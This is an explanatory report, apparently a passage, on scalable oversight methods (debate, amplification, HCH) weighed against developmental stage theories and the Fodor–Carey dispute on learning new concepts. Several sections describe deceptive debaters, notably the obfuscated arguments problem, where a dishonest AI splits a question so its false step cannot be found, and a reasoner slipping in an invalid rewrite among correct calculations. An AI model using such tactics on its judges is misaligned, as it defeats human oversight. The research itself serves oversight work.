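# Whether higher-stage reasoning can be broken into steps that a lower-stage judge can check

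## The question, and the two hypotheses that conflict

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot evaluate directly. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI proposed two methods for it, debate and amplification. Both assume that a hard piece of reasoning can be split into small steps, and that someone who could never have produced the whole can still judge the steps. Developmental psychologists in the tradition of Jean Piaget hold that thinking develops through stages, and that each stage organises thought in a new way instead of adding more of the same. If they are right, the assumption looks doubtful, because cutting a higher-stage argument into pieces that a lower-stage judge can follow may remove what made it higher-stage. What could the judge then reliably learn from the pieces?

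In this report, the *judge* is the person or program that decides whether to accept a claim from a more capable reasoner. A *step* is a part of an argument small enough for the judge to assess on its own.

### A proof in unknown mathematics

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a case that illustrates most of the difficulty. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge does not know most of the words in the lemma, the theorem or the definition, so the two systems keep narrowing the dispute until only one small inference remains. Both agree that the "free functor" from sets to groups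 is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique.

A judge who knows no category theory (the field these terms come from) can see that Alice is wrong. The argument has the same form as "The heir is the king's eldest child, there is one king, and a king has one eldest child, so there is one heir." Alice also can't switch to attacking one of the premises, because she began by saying where the *first* flaw was.

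So the judge correctly awards the point to Bob, but she still does not know what an adjoint is, why a mathematician would want one, or what the thousands of pages are for. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy. They asked whether people are any good at checking sentences full of words they do not understand, and whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. Even this example gives some reason for unease. When category theorists call left adjoints unique, they mean that any two candidates are interchangeable for mathematical purposes, not that only one exists. A judge who reads "unique" in the ordinary sense judges the inference correctly but comes away with a false belief about the conclusion.

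### Stages, and splitting

Piaget's best-known scheme has four stages from infancy to adolescence: sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete-operational and formal-operational. According to *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages* (Winstanley, 2022), Piaget's various schemes have three features in common: each stage has particular mental structures, children go through the stages in a fixed order without skipping any, and each new stage preserves the earlier structures inside qualitatively different ones. Piaget called a system of operations that work together a *structured whole*. Lawrence Kohlberg proposed stages of moral reasoning, and *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) presents his work as an outstanding example of research in the Piagetian tradition. Michael Commons later shifted attention from the person to the task. His measure, *hierarchical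 complexity*, counts how many times a task requires actions that organise lower-order actions.

Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, questioned whether stages explain anything. He argued that many of Piaget's sequences are fixed because the later ability consists of the earlier one with something added. Nobody could acquire the two in the opposite order, so the order is no evidence of a new organisation of thought. This objection matters here because an ability built by addition sounds like one that could be taken apart again. Winstanley discusses another difficulty, the unevenness of children's performance. Children understand that reshaping an object leaves its amount of matter unchanged well before they understand the same about its weight, and they understand it about volume later still, although in theory one mental structure serves for all three.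 A "lower-stage judge" is therefore an idealisation, since real people may reason at different levels about different material.

The opposing hypothesis, called *factored cognition*, is that difficult thinking can be split into small subtasks, each done by someone who sees only a little of the context. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a nonprofit that set out to study the hypothesis, illustrates it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which usually isn't enough if the question is about an unfamiliar field of physics. The person is then allowed to delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have only 15 minutes each but work so fast that the answers come back at once. If every copy gets 100 copies of its own, there are 10,100 assistants, and further levels can be added in the same way. Ought asked which tasks, if any, would stay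 out of reach, and did not claim to know.

The two hypotheses do not quite contradict each other as stated. Someone who believes in factored cognition need not deny that hard thinking has an organisation. The organisation could sit in the pattern of questions and answers, outside any one head. Stage theorists make a claim about what a single mind can organise. The collision comes when somebody has to decide how to split the question or how to put the answers together. If that decision itself takes the higher-stage structure, then a team of lower-stage minds lacks it, however large the team. (Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of amplification, calls a gap in ability that amplification never crosses an *obstruction*.)

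### Amplification and debate

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this kind of delegation into a training method. A human, H, takes a question, asks copies of an AI system, X, a series of subquestions, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. X then learns to predict that answer. As long as H and the copies of X together do a little better than X alone, X improves, and the next round starts from a stronger X. *Amplification* means building a stronger question-answerer by letting a weaker one split questions and consult copies of itself. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Further copies can split these questions again, down to waiting times and the interest rate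 on the debt.

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of X so that they outperform one copy. Their experiments didn't test this, because a hand-written program split up the tasks instead of a human. They trained X on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers, so the training loop works. But they concede that these results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

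Training discards the tree of subquestions, and the trained X may answer using heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it all at once. As a result, although the human supervised steps during training, X may later give answers without anyone having checked any steps behind them.

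In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other and narrow the dispute to a point that a weaker judge decides. Irving and colleagues define it as a zero-sum game in which both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true thing. Both may give the same answer, since neither has an assigned side. The judge sees only one path through the branching argument, but she can infer something about the rest because an opponent with every reason to find a mistake helped choose that path. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

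*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday case. One system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The writer traces through the function, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A human can then look up the version and decide, without having understood the change.

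*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debate resembles factored cognition, since both reduce a hard question to something a person can manage. But in basic amplification a human has to think up the subquestions, whereas in debate the judge only has to judge the final point the debaters reach. Irving and colleagues count this as an apparent advantage when humans can't find good subquestions.

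### What "checking" can mean

In each of these examples somebody checks something, but the word covers three achievements that need not go together.

To check *validity*, a judge checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Splitting the reasoning into steps does the least harm to this kind of check, because an inference can be valid whatever its words refer to. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three neighbouring statements at a time. In theory, such a judge loses nothing essential, but they add that real people judging this way might be weaker or make more mistakes.

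A judge checks *meaning* when she confirms that the terms and the conclusion mean what she thinks they mean. The judge of the functor argument did not do this, and checking the inference more carefully would not have helped her.

The judge checks *relevance* when she establishes that the whole answers the question that matters. Even if every estimate and sum in the transit comparison is right, the comparison may leave out whether the people along the route want the line, because nobody put that question into the tree. The human who looks up the library version learns who was right about one function, but not whether the customer needed the change. In a debate, the opponent could raise such an objection, but it helps only if the judge can understand why it matters.

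A judge who can check one of these may not be able to check the others. A city councillor may know what a transit system is for and what "average waiting time" means, but be unable to check the forecast that produced the number. She can judge relevance and meaning but not validity, the reverse of the judge in the functor case. Go is an exception, though perhaps a misleading one. Irving and colleagues point out that a novice can judge a contest between two superhuman players by checking that the moves are legal and counting the score. That works because the rules also define winning, which is all that anyone asked about, whereas most questions have no rules that settle meaning and relevance.

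Irving and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that when people can handle a concept mechanically, a judge can verify that the debaters followed the procedure. But people routinely reason with concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, and debates about those are much harder to run. If stage theorists are right, a lower-stage judge's errors should mostly concern meaning and relevance, which depend on how the parts of an argument fit together. A single small inference may well require only reasoning at the judge's own stage.

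### Producing, checking and the reliable signal

Checking an argument is often far easier than producing one. Irving and colleagues compare these tasks to two classes of problem in computer science. A computer can quickly find the answer to a problem in P, and can quickly check a proposed answer to a problem in NP. Similarly, a person who could not steer a robot through a backflip can still see whether the robot did one. Debate is a proposal for harder cases, where an answer has flaws too subtle for the person to notice unaided or, harder still, where the criticisms also have subtle flaws.

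The distinction matters for the argument from stages because stage researchers have relied heavily on what people can produce. In a typical Piagetian experiment, as Winstanley describes it, children attempt a task and the researcher sorts their performance into success, partial success or failure. The score does not measure whether a child who fails to find a solution could recognise a good one. We therefore need further evidence to conclude that a judge who could not have produced a piece of reasoning also cannot tell whether it is right.

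A supervisor needs a *reliable signal*, meaning a verdict by the judge that tracks whether the claim is true even when the reasoner is trying to mislead. This requires both *soundness*, which means the judge almost never accepts a false claim, and *completeness*, which means she almost always accepts a true claim that someone defends honestly. If she accepts every claim, the procedure is perfectly complete but her verdicts are useless. Suppose half of all claims are true, and she accepts 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Her acceptance then raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 51%. If she accepts only 70% of the true ones but just 5% of the false ones, her acceptance raises it to about 93%, although she rejects three in ten true claims. Irving and colleagues similarly favor soundness. They would be content with a debate that ends in an honest admission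 of ignorance, but regard a successful lie as a possible disaster.

Much of the difficulty comes from the condition "even when the reasoner is trying to mislead". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises the question of whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception, and whether lying stays harder than telling the truth once statements are no longer easy to fact-check. Splitting an argument into steps can even help a dishonest debater. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater divides an easy question into subquestions so hard that the honest opponent cannot find the one answered falsely, though both debaters know it exists. The judge is then left with a false conclusion and a set of steps in which nobody can show her a fault.

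Having a reliable signal requires less than understanding. In the functor case, the judge had a reliable signal about the inference but not about what the theorem meant.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole question. Conceptual arguments can show which abilities a judge would need, but not whether people have them. Theorems in complexity theory establish what an idealised judge can learn from debaters with enormous computing power, and theorems in logic establish when a weaker system of rules can certify the results of a stronger one, but neither can establish how closely a human resembles the idealised judge. Machine-checked proofs show that people can confirm an argument is valid without understanding it, but they come from a field where every step can be made exact, and they leave open whether the same could happen in economics or law. Developmental experiments can test whether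 people follow reasoning above their own stage, but usually nobody is trying to deceive them. Oversight experiments can add deception, but a judge who lacks only information is different from one who lacks a stage of reasoning. Game-playing programs that already surpass people let researchers study superhuman reasoning directly, but only in domains where scoring rules already define a good answer.

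## What stage theories say is new at each stage

Whether a lower-stage judge can check higher-stage reasoning step by step depends on what the higher stage adds. If it adds ideas she can't express, she won't understand some of the steps, however small they are. If it adds a better way to organize ideas she already has, she may follow every step and still not understand the whole argument. Piaget, Kohlberg and Commons gave different accounts of what a higher stage adds.

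### Piaget's structured wholes and Kohlberg's criteria

Piaget's analysis of adolescent logic shows what he meant by a structured whole. Suppose someone is testing the claim that thin rods bend. The four possible cases are thin rods that bend, thin rods that don't, thick rods that bend, and thick rods that don't. Each case may or may not turn up, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns of findings. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3* explains that these patterns correspond to the 16 operators of propositional logic. "If a rod is thin, it bends" is the pattern in which every case turns up except thin rods that don't bend.

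Piaget also described how a person moves between the patterns. Negating "if it is thin, it bends" gives "it is thin and does not bend". Replacing each half with its opposite gives "if it is not thin, it does not bend", which is equivalent to "if it bends, it is thin". Making both changes gives "it bends and is not thin". Applying any two of these three changes in turn has the same effect as applying the third, so a person can move from claim to claim without leaving the system.

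A young child can pick up a rod and report correctly that it is thin and stiff. An adolescent who has the whole structure also knows to look for such a rod, and knows that it refutes one claim but not others. The child could therefore check every observation in the adolescent's argument, but might be unable to tell whether the observations establish its conclusion.

Kohlberg wanted his moral stages to be stages in this demanding sense. According to Dawson (2001), in *Layers of Structure*, he and his colleague Cheryl Armon separated the content of what people say from the "hard" structure behind it, and thought that only hard structures could meet four criteria inherited from Piaget:

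- Qualitative difference: a later stage reorganises what a person knows and does not merely extend it.
- Fixed order: everyone goes through the stages in the same sequence.
- Structured whole: a person's answers to different problems show the same underlying organisation.
- Hierarchical integration: the later stage takes the earlier one into itself.

Kohlberg claimed his moral stages met all four. Armon, who had worked out a similar sequence for ideas about the good life, thought hers still needed validation.

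Of these criteria, only qualitative difference and the structured whole count against splitting higher-stage reasoning into steps. If a step has its meaning only within the whole, a judge who sees the step alone may be checking a different claim from the one intended. Hierarchical integration favors splitting, because a higher-stage argument should then contain plenty of lower-stage reasoning that the judge can check. A fixed order is weak evidence either way, since, as Brainerd argued, abilities that grow by simple addition would also appear in a fixed order.

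### Commons's conditions and the distributive law

In Commons's task-based model, as Dawson describes it, a higher-order action meets three conditions. It is defined in terms of actions of the next lower order, it organises and transforms those actions, and it does so in a new and non-arbitrary way that the lower-order actions could not have achieved alone.

The condition about arbitrariness excludes tasks such as 3 + (4 + 1), where a person can add the numbers in any order and get 8, so the task is only a longer chain of additions. In 3 × (4 + 1), order matters, because adding first gives 15, while multiplying 3 by 4 and then adding 1 gives 13. Commons uses this example for what he calls the distributive act, which is one order above adding and multiplying because it coordinates them. Making a task longer does not raise its order. Finding out how a hundred pennies landed takes a hundred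 yes-or-no questions instead of one, but in Commons's terms it has the same hierarchical complexity as finding out how one penny landed.

*Presenting the Formal Theory of Hierarchical Complexity* (2008) turns these ideas into axioms that assign every task a natural number as its order, so no task can fall between two orders. A person's stage on a set of tasks is the highest order among the tasks she completes successfully.

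Now give the example to a judge who can add and multiply but does not know the distributive law. A more advanced reasoner writes:

3 × (4 + 1) = 3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 12 + 3 = 15

The judge confirms that 3 × 4 is 12, that 3 × 1 is 3 and that 12 + 3 is 15. None of these calculations shows why 3 × (4 + 1) may be rewritten as 3 × 4 + 3 × 1. A dishonest reasoner could write 3 × (4 + 1) = 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and every calculation would again be correct, since 3 × 4 is 12 and 12 + 1 is 13. The mistake is in rewriting 3 × (4 + 1) as 3 × 4 + 1, a step that isn't a calculation.

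With actual numbers, the judge can catch a wrong answer to 3 × (4 + 1) without knowing the distributive law, because she can add 4 and 1 to get 5, then multiply by 3 to get 15. A thousand such examples might make her confident that a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c for all numbers, but they would not prove it.

Someone could help her in two ways. The first is to give her the law as a rule: multiply the outside number by each number in the bracket, then add the results. She could then check whether any line of working obeys the rule, but she would have to take the rule itself on trust. The second is to draw three rows of five dots with a vertical line after the fourth column. She can count 12 dots on one side, 3 on the other and 15 altogether, and may notice that dots can be split this way for any number of rows and columns. But if she does, she has arguably performed the distributive act herself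 and is no longer a lower-stage judge.

By Commons's own conditions, then, the parts of a higher-order action are lower-order actions. The novelty is in how they are coordinated. This is a good deal more favourable to splitting than Piaget's language of wholes suggests. In the model, people can follow a list of acts in sequence at the preoperational order, far below formal reasoning, so a written list could take someone through a procedure she could never have devised. What the list leaves out is the reason why the acts come in that order. (Commons's example also shows how little a correct answer can reveal, since anyone who adds the numbers in the bracket first will get 15 without using the distributive law at all.)

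### Three meanings of "new"

Stage theorists use "new" for at least three different things, and each leads to a different expectation about splitting.

A higher stage might bring concepts that a lower-stage judge cannot express. Splitting an argument more finely would not help, because the smallest steps would still contain those concepts. The judge could check the form of an inference but not its meaning, as in the functor debate. A definition would help her only if it used terms she already had, and in that case she could already have expressed the concept.

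A higher stage might instead organise parts that the lower-stage thinker already has, as Commons's conditions describe. The judge should then do well on individual steps and badly where several answers combine into one. In the transit comparison, she might verify the cost and the waiting times but accept a poor way of weighing them against each other. Splitting would help more if someone could turn the combination into a further step with a rule she can apply. The benefit would also depend on who chooses the split, since a lower-stage human in amplification may be unable to think of the right subquestions.

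Or the whole may just be too large to hold in mind. Then splitting ought to work, given enough paper and patience, and the judge's failures should depend on how many things she must consider at once. Dawson mentions a suggestion by the psychologist Graeme Halford that advanced thought relies on "chunking", in which a person summarises several operations as one idea and so frees room for others. A judge could do much the same with notes. (Whether smaller pieces and outside support do make up for limited working memory is a matter for experiments.)

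Even in this last case, the whole has to divide into the right parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then combines ten of these into a larger unit, and so on, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Hora's advantage depends on units that hold together by themselves. If the meaning of each claim in an argument depended on twenty others, a judge would have no such units to check, however many people helped her.

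Simon also described complex systems in a way that fits the organisational meaning of "new". He wrote that the whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that someone who knows the parts and how they interact may still find it hard to work out what the whole will do. If higher-stage reasoning is like this, a lower-stage judge could in principle work out the whole from its parts, but may be unable to in practice.

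The three meanings are easy to confuse. *In Defense of the Neo-Piagetian Approach* (Licato and Bringsjord, 2011) lists the assumptions of the neo-Piagetians, who kept much of Piaget's theory while answering its critics. These include that there are upper limits to the kinds of thought a child can have, and that development changes the structure of concepts. Yet many neo-Piagetians trace the limits to working memory. If they are right, some thoughts that seem to need new concepts only need more working memory than the child has.

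Dawson's account of Commons's model also treats the orders less uniformly than the three conditions do. At most orders, she writes, people build on the concepts of the order below. Concepts of a distinct kind appear at only four orders: symbols at the sensory-motor, representations at the preoperational, abstractions at the abstract, and principles at the metasystematic. Between these points, reasoning repeats a cycle of defining single ideas, linking them in a line, and coordinating several at once. If so, reasoning should be harder to split into steps at some orders than at others. A judge who already thinks in abstractions might follow a more advanced argument made of abstractions in pieces, but have much more trouble with one that depends on principles governing whole systems of abstractions. This would be worth testing because it predicts where checking should fail.

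### Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a stronger logic

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against Piaget's view that children learn their way from a weaker system of concepts to a stronger one. If Fodor was right, debaters may be able to teach a judge some concepts she lacks, but not those that require a stronger system of concepts than hers. He presented the argument in October 1975 at Royaumont Abbey near Paris, during a debate between Piaget and Noam Chomsky. In *Language and Learning*, the published record of the meeting, Piattelli-Palmarini placed Fodor's talk under the heading "On the Impossibility of Acquiring 'More Powerful' Structures".

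Fodor assumed that learning something means forming a hypothesis and testing it against experience. On this view, a child whose logic has "and", "or", "not" and names for particular things, but nothing that means "all", would have to learn the word "all" by forming a hypothesis such as "'All the cups are red' is true when every cup is red." But she lacks the idea of "every". If there are three cups, she can think "this one is red, and this one is red, and this one is red", which comes close but doesn't rule out a fourth cup somewhere else. A longer list would have the same problem. She can form the right hypothesis only if she already has the stronger logic, and experience can't confirm a hypothesis she is unable to form.

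In the blog post *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (2014), the linguist Norbert Hornstein defends the argument as close to a tautology. He argues that every available theory of learning describes how experience selects among hypotheses the learner can already represent, but not where the concepts in those hypotheses come from. He points out that stages are still possible, since a child's later system may well be stronger than her earlier one if it arises through maturation, as adult teeth do, rather than through learning.

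Fodor went further and concluded that almost all the concepts we express with simple words are innate. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out Fodor's reasoning in three premises: all learning is the confirmation of hypotheses, a learner can form a new concept only by logically combining concepts she already has, and concepts such as "dog" are not logical combinations of other concepts. It follows that nobody learns such concepts. Carey counts over 500,000 words for them in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Fodor later decided that he didn't need the third premise, but he still concluded that concept learning is impossible.

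If Fodor was right that people can learn only what they can already represent, a judge could not acquire a stronger logic by following an argument one step at a time. But she might not need to, because checking that a step obeys a rule requires much less than possessing the concepts in it. Logicians can say exactly when a weaker formal theory can be used to justify the results of a stronger one. And if people are born with nearly all the concepts they will ever use, two adults at different stages could express the same things. They would differ only in which concepts they use and how they have organised them, and those gaps are easier to bridge. This would not hold for a reasoner whose concepts lay outside those available to humans.

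Licato and Bringsjord similarly postulate that people with a normal brain, upbringing and enough education come to reason at the level of elementary first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". They admit that this is controversial, and one well-known reason to doubt it is that educated adults fail simple tests of "if … then" reasoning in experiments. If the postulate is true, Fodor's gap between logics separates young children from adults, so adult judges have already crossed it.

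### Carey's reply

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, thinks that people do learn new concepts, and that this sometimes involves a break with their earlier ones. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), she writes that the later conceptual systems are more powerful than the earlier ones and sometimes incommensurable with them, meaning that neither system can fully express the other's concepts. In her 2014 reply, she accepts that most concepts expressed by simple words have no definition, but rejects the two premises about learning.

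One of Carey's counterexamples is the indigo bunting, which migrates over 3,500 miles each way and steers by the stars. A fixed picture of the North Star could hardly be innate, because the part of the sky that marks north shifts over thousands of years. Instead, a nestling registers the point around which the night sky turns and stores the pattern of stars near it. When researchers rotated a planetarium sky around an arbitrary point, the birds later took that point for north. The bunting acquires a new representation without testing hypotheses or combining earlier concepts. Carey thinks people acquire concepts like "kangaroo" just as directly, by seeing a kangaroo and opening a mental file for things of that kind.

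These are easy cases, because the learner already has a place prepared for the new item. Carey's hard case is number. Before children understand counting they have, on her account, three ways of dealing with quantity. They can compare amounts roughly, they can keep track of up to three individual objects, and they know words such as "a" and "some". None of these can represent exactly ten. She describes how children get there in a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine:

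1. Soon after their second birthday, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four …" while pointing at things one at a time. At first the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d".
2. Over the following year or more, they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and perhaps "four", by matching each word to a remembered set of that size.
3. They notice that when they count three things, they stop at the word they already use for three things.
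4. They line up the order of the words with the order of sets that grow by one, and infer that each next word stands for one more.

Number words start out as placeholders that have relations to each other but little other meaning. A child at that point resembles the judge in the functor argument. She might catch a playmate who skips a toy or says "five" before "four", because those mistakes break the counting routine. But she doesn't yet know that the last word in a count gives the size of the set, and she can't hand over five toys when asked.

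Carey claims that bootstrapping increases what a child can express. The philosopher Georges Rey argued that it only describes how the child comes to use something she had all along. In his terms, a concept may be *possessed* without being *manifest*, and Carey's studies concern only manifest concepts. Carey answers that possession in this sense is empty, since every concept anyone ever acquires would count as possessed at birth. But she says she would withdraw her claim if children are born with a logic as strong as the one in a computer model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues. Starting with that logic and concepts for sets of one to four things, the model searched through over 11,000 hypotheses and learned to count to ten using only logical combination. Carey doubts that children are born with such a strong logic, but nobody had studied the logic of infants enough to know.

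Licato and Bringsjord reach a similar position by a different argument. In their account, a thinker combines familiar concepts in several ways and discards the combinations that conflict with what she knows. They grant that this checking may itself need an innate logic of some strength.

Other critics question bootstrapping itself. Spelke (2011), also a developmental psychologist, gives reasons in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* to doubt that children acquire number this way. Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* asks how a child can arrive at something entirely new by interpreting the placeholders with only what she already has. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick suggest that such accounts describe how learning happens without explaining how it is possible. The dispute is still open. *Ever since language and learning*, a retrospective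 on the Royaumont debate, sides with Fodor, while *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) uses ideas from computer science and information theory to argue that people do learn new concepts in an important sense.

For a judge, how long bootstrapping takes may matter more than whether it works as Carey claims. American middle-class children take another year and a half to two years to get from reciting the number words to understanding them, even though adults around them use those words every day. Carey adds that many people never acquire some scientific concepts despite years of teaching. A judge is therefore unlikely to acquire a hard concept during a single debate.

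### Whether stages hold together

All of this would matter most if each person had a single stage, one organisation of thought that limited everything they could judge, but the evidence for that is weak. Commons treats the uneven performance described earlier, which Piagetians call *décalage*, as normal. In his model the tasks form a strict hierarchy, but a person may perform at different orders in different areas, and he does not claim that performance forms a structured whole. Piaget himself may not have wanted to defend the idea of a structured whole very strongly. American psychologists know him for his stages, but *Jean Piaget's Genetic Epistemology* maintains that he gave them much less weight than his readers do.

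The psychologist John Flavell argued in 1971 that a stage's abilities develop gradually, and that many mature only after the next stage is supposed to have begun. Robert Siegler later found that a child often uses several strategies for the same kind of problem within a short time. As children get older, they use the better strategies more often but still sometimes use the cruder ones. This suggests that one verdict from a person checking reasoning is a poor guide to what that person can judge, even within a single subject.

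Brainerd objected that Piaget's structures only describe behaviour, that they often describe the task and not the child, and that they aren't unique to the stages they should define. If a problem can be solved only by combining two relations, everyone who solves it combines two relations, and crediting them with a "structure" adds no explanation. He compared such explanations to telling a mother that her baby sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage. A stage explains behaviour only if it has a cause that researchers can measure separately from that behaviour, as they can measure the nerve development behind the swimming movements of salamander embryos. Commons's model avoids part of this objection because it explicitly describes tasks. But for the same reason, a task's order doesn't by itself explain why someone fails at it or show whether she could check another person's solution.

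Within a narrow area, people can be so consistent that their reasoning looks like a structured whole. Carey reports that a child who understands only "one" on a number task understands only "one" on all the others, and that children who have worked out how counting tells you how many things there are succeed on all the tasks.

Dawson and Commons looked for such consistency more broadly with Rasch analysis, a statistical method that places people and test items on one scale. If θ is a person's ability and b is an item's difficulty, the model sets the log-odds of success at θ − b. If complexity grows gradually, the items should spread fairly evenly along the scale, but if orders of complexity are real steps, the items should cluster at each order, with gaps in between. Commons holds that such gaps appear, and he, Dawson and others used Rasch scores on balance-beam problems to support the orders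 in his model.

Gaps between items are weaker evidence for stages than they look. A test with only one-digit and six-digit sums would probably show a gap too, because nobody wrote the items in between. Scores from open interviews are somewhat better evidence, since interviewees choose what to say. Dawson reports an analysis of 378 interviews in which people aged 5 to 86 discussed moral problems. Raters scored the interviews by both Kohlberg's system and Commons's, and the two sets of scores correlated at .92 after correction for measurement error. The Commons scores also showed spurts and plateaus, as a stage theory predicts. The correlation is impressive because Kohlberg's raters match what people say to examples in a manual, while Commons's raters look for order of abstraction and logical form. However, two measures of smooth growth could agree just as well. The spurts and plateaus bear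 more directly on stages, although raters who sort statements into whole orders may produce some of that pattern themselves.

In a sample of moral interviews, the scores of a person who averaged one of Kohlberg's three higher stages spread over .60 to .85 of a stage on average. At the two lower stages, the spread was a full stage. Dawson attributes the wider spread either to less coherent thinking at the lower stages or to a poorly specified bottom end of Kohlberg's scale. Adults discussing moral problems still seem to stay fairly close to one level. This gives some support to the idea of a moral "stage", but it isn't evidence that the same person would reason at that level about physics.

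*Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* (Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, 1984) reports a result much less favorable to stages. The study used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read six moral dilemmas and rate the importance of various considerations. Each consideration reflects one of Kohlberg's stages from 2 to 6, with stage 5 divided into 5A and 5B. An earlier study had found the stages in their expected order, but its oldest group consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students of moral philosophy, whose training may have mattered more than their age. Hofmann and colleagues recruited 234 people, 78 in each of three age groups, and the oldest group was mainly graduate students in education.

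If the stages lie along one line of development, ratings for neighbouring stages should correlate most strongly, but often they didn't. Ratings for stage 5A correlated .62 with stage 3 but only .43 with its neighbour 5B, and stage 6 correlated .44 with stage 4 but .30 with 5B. The oldest group averaged .02 and the youngest .03 on the single developmental scale the researchers extracted, so age made no difference. Two other predictions about how the stages should line up failed too.

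Hofmann and colleagues blamed the test rather than Kohlberg's theory, suggesting that the test might not measure what it was built to measure. They may be right, and one failed replication with volunteers from a school and a university can't settle the question. But the result is still relevant here, because the Defining Issues Test is closer than Kohlberg's interviews to what a judge does. In the interviews people produce their own moral arguments, while in the test they assess considerations someone else has written. If people's assessments don't line up by stage as their own arguments seem to, then the stage at which someone argues may be a poor guide to what she can judge.

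## The case for and against splitting up hard thinking

Paul Christiano explains amplification with the question of whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A question-answering system, A, can't answer this, but a person with a time limit of twenty seconds can ask A other questions. She asks how people measure solubility, and A answers that they measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams. For sugar, the answer is 2 kilograms. She concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

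Christiano calls the person and A working together A⁺, and defines the answer of A⁺ as whatever answer the person has when time runs out. A⁺ is "better" than A only in the quality of its answers, since it uses far more time and computation. A supplied the definition and both figures, but the person had to decide what to ask and see that comparing the figures would settle the matter. That was easy here, but the dispute over amplification is about whether people can still do it when the subject is beyond their understanding.

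### HCH, the limit of amplification

In the next round the person consults A⁺ instead of A, and later rounds continue the same way. If the starting system answers nothing, the first round yields the person on her own, the second yields a person who can consult a person, and so on. Under some technical assumptions, the series approaches a limit very similar to what Christiano calls *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He describes a man named Hugh whose question-answering machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies without end.

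Nobody could build HCH, but it is useful as a limit because anything it can't do is also beyond any finite number of rounds. Christiano also offered HCH as a way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", and its defenders often compare it to one person thinking for a very long time. For example, someone choosing where to live could have one copy of themselves study house prices in a neighbourhood and another study its safety. A third could judge the neighbourhood as a whole, and others could compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. But the choice of a home is easy to divide into places and features, and the comparison with long thought assumes that other problems are too.

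In the simplest version of HCH, each copy sees only one question and the answers to the subquestions it asks. In the version Christiano came to prefer, copies can also send messages to each other and share a memory. By following simple instructions, such a team could in principle run any program by hand. This doesn't settle the matter in favour of splitting, because a team that runs a program without understanding it has checked only that it followed the instructions.

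### Reachability and obstructions

To state what amplification can achieve, Christiano compares *policies*, complete ways of turning inputs into outputs. One policy is at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation we expect to arise. A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺, the amplified version of A, is at least as good as C, or if C is reachable from some policy B that is itself reachable from A. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from the one that answers nothing.

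An *obstruction* divides all policies into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never makes it at least as good as one in the higher group. If some policy is unreachable from A, there is an obstruction in which the lower group contains every policy reachable from A and the higher group contains the rest. If amplifying a policy in the lower group could make it at least as good as one in the higher group, that higher-group policy would also be reachable from A and so would belong in the lower group.

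Christiano's idea of an obstruction is the closest thing in the literature on AI oversight to a gap between stages. A team can't get across an obstruction by adding copies or rounds, just as, on Piaget's account, more concrete thinking doesn't add up to formal thinking. Christiano also gives a version with a numerical score, where the obstruction is a threshold that amplification never raises the score past. If the score were the highest order of task in Commons's model that a policy completes, and amplification never raised it from one order to the next, the developmental gap would be an obstruction in Christiano's sense.

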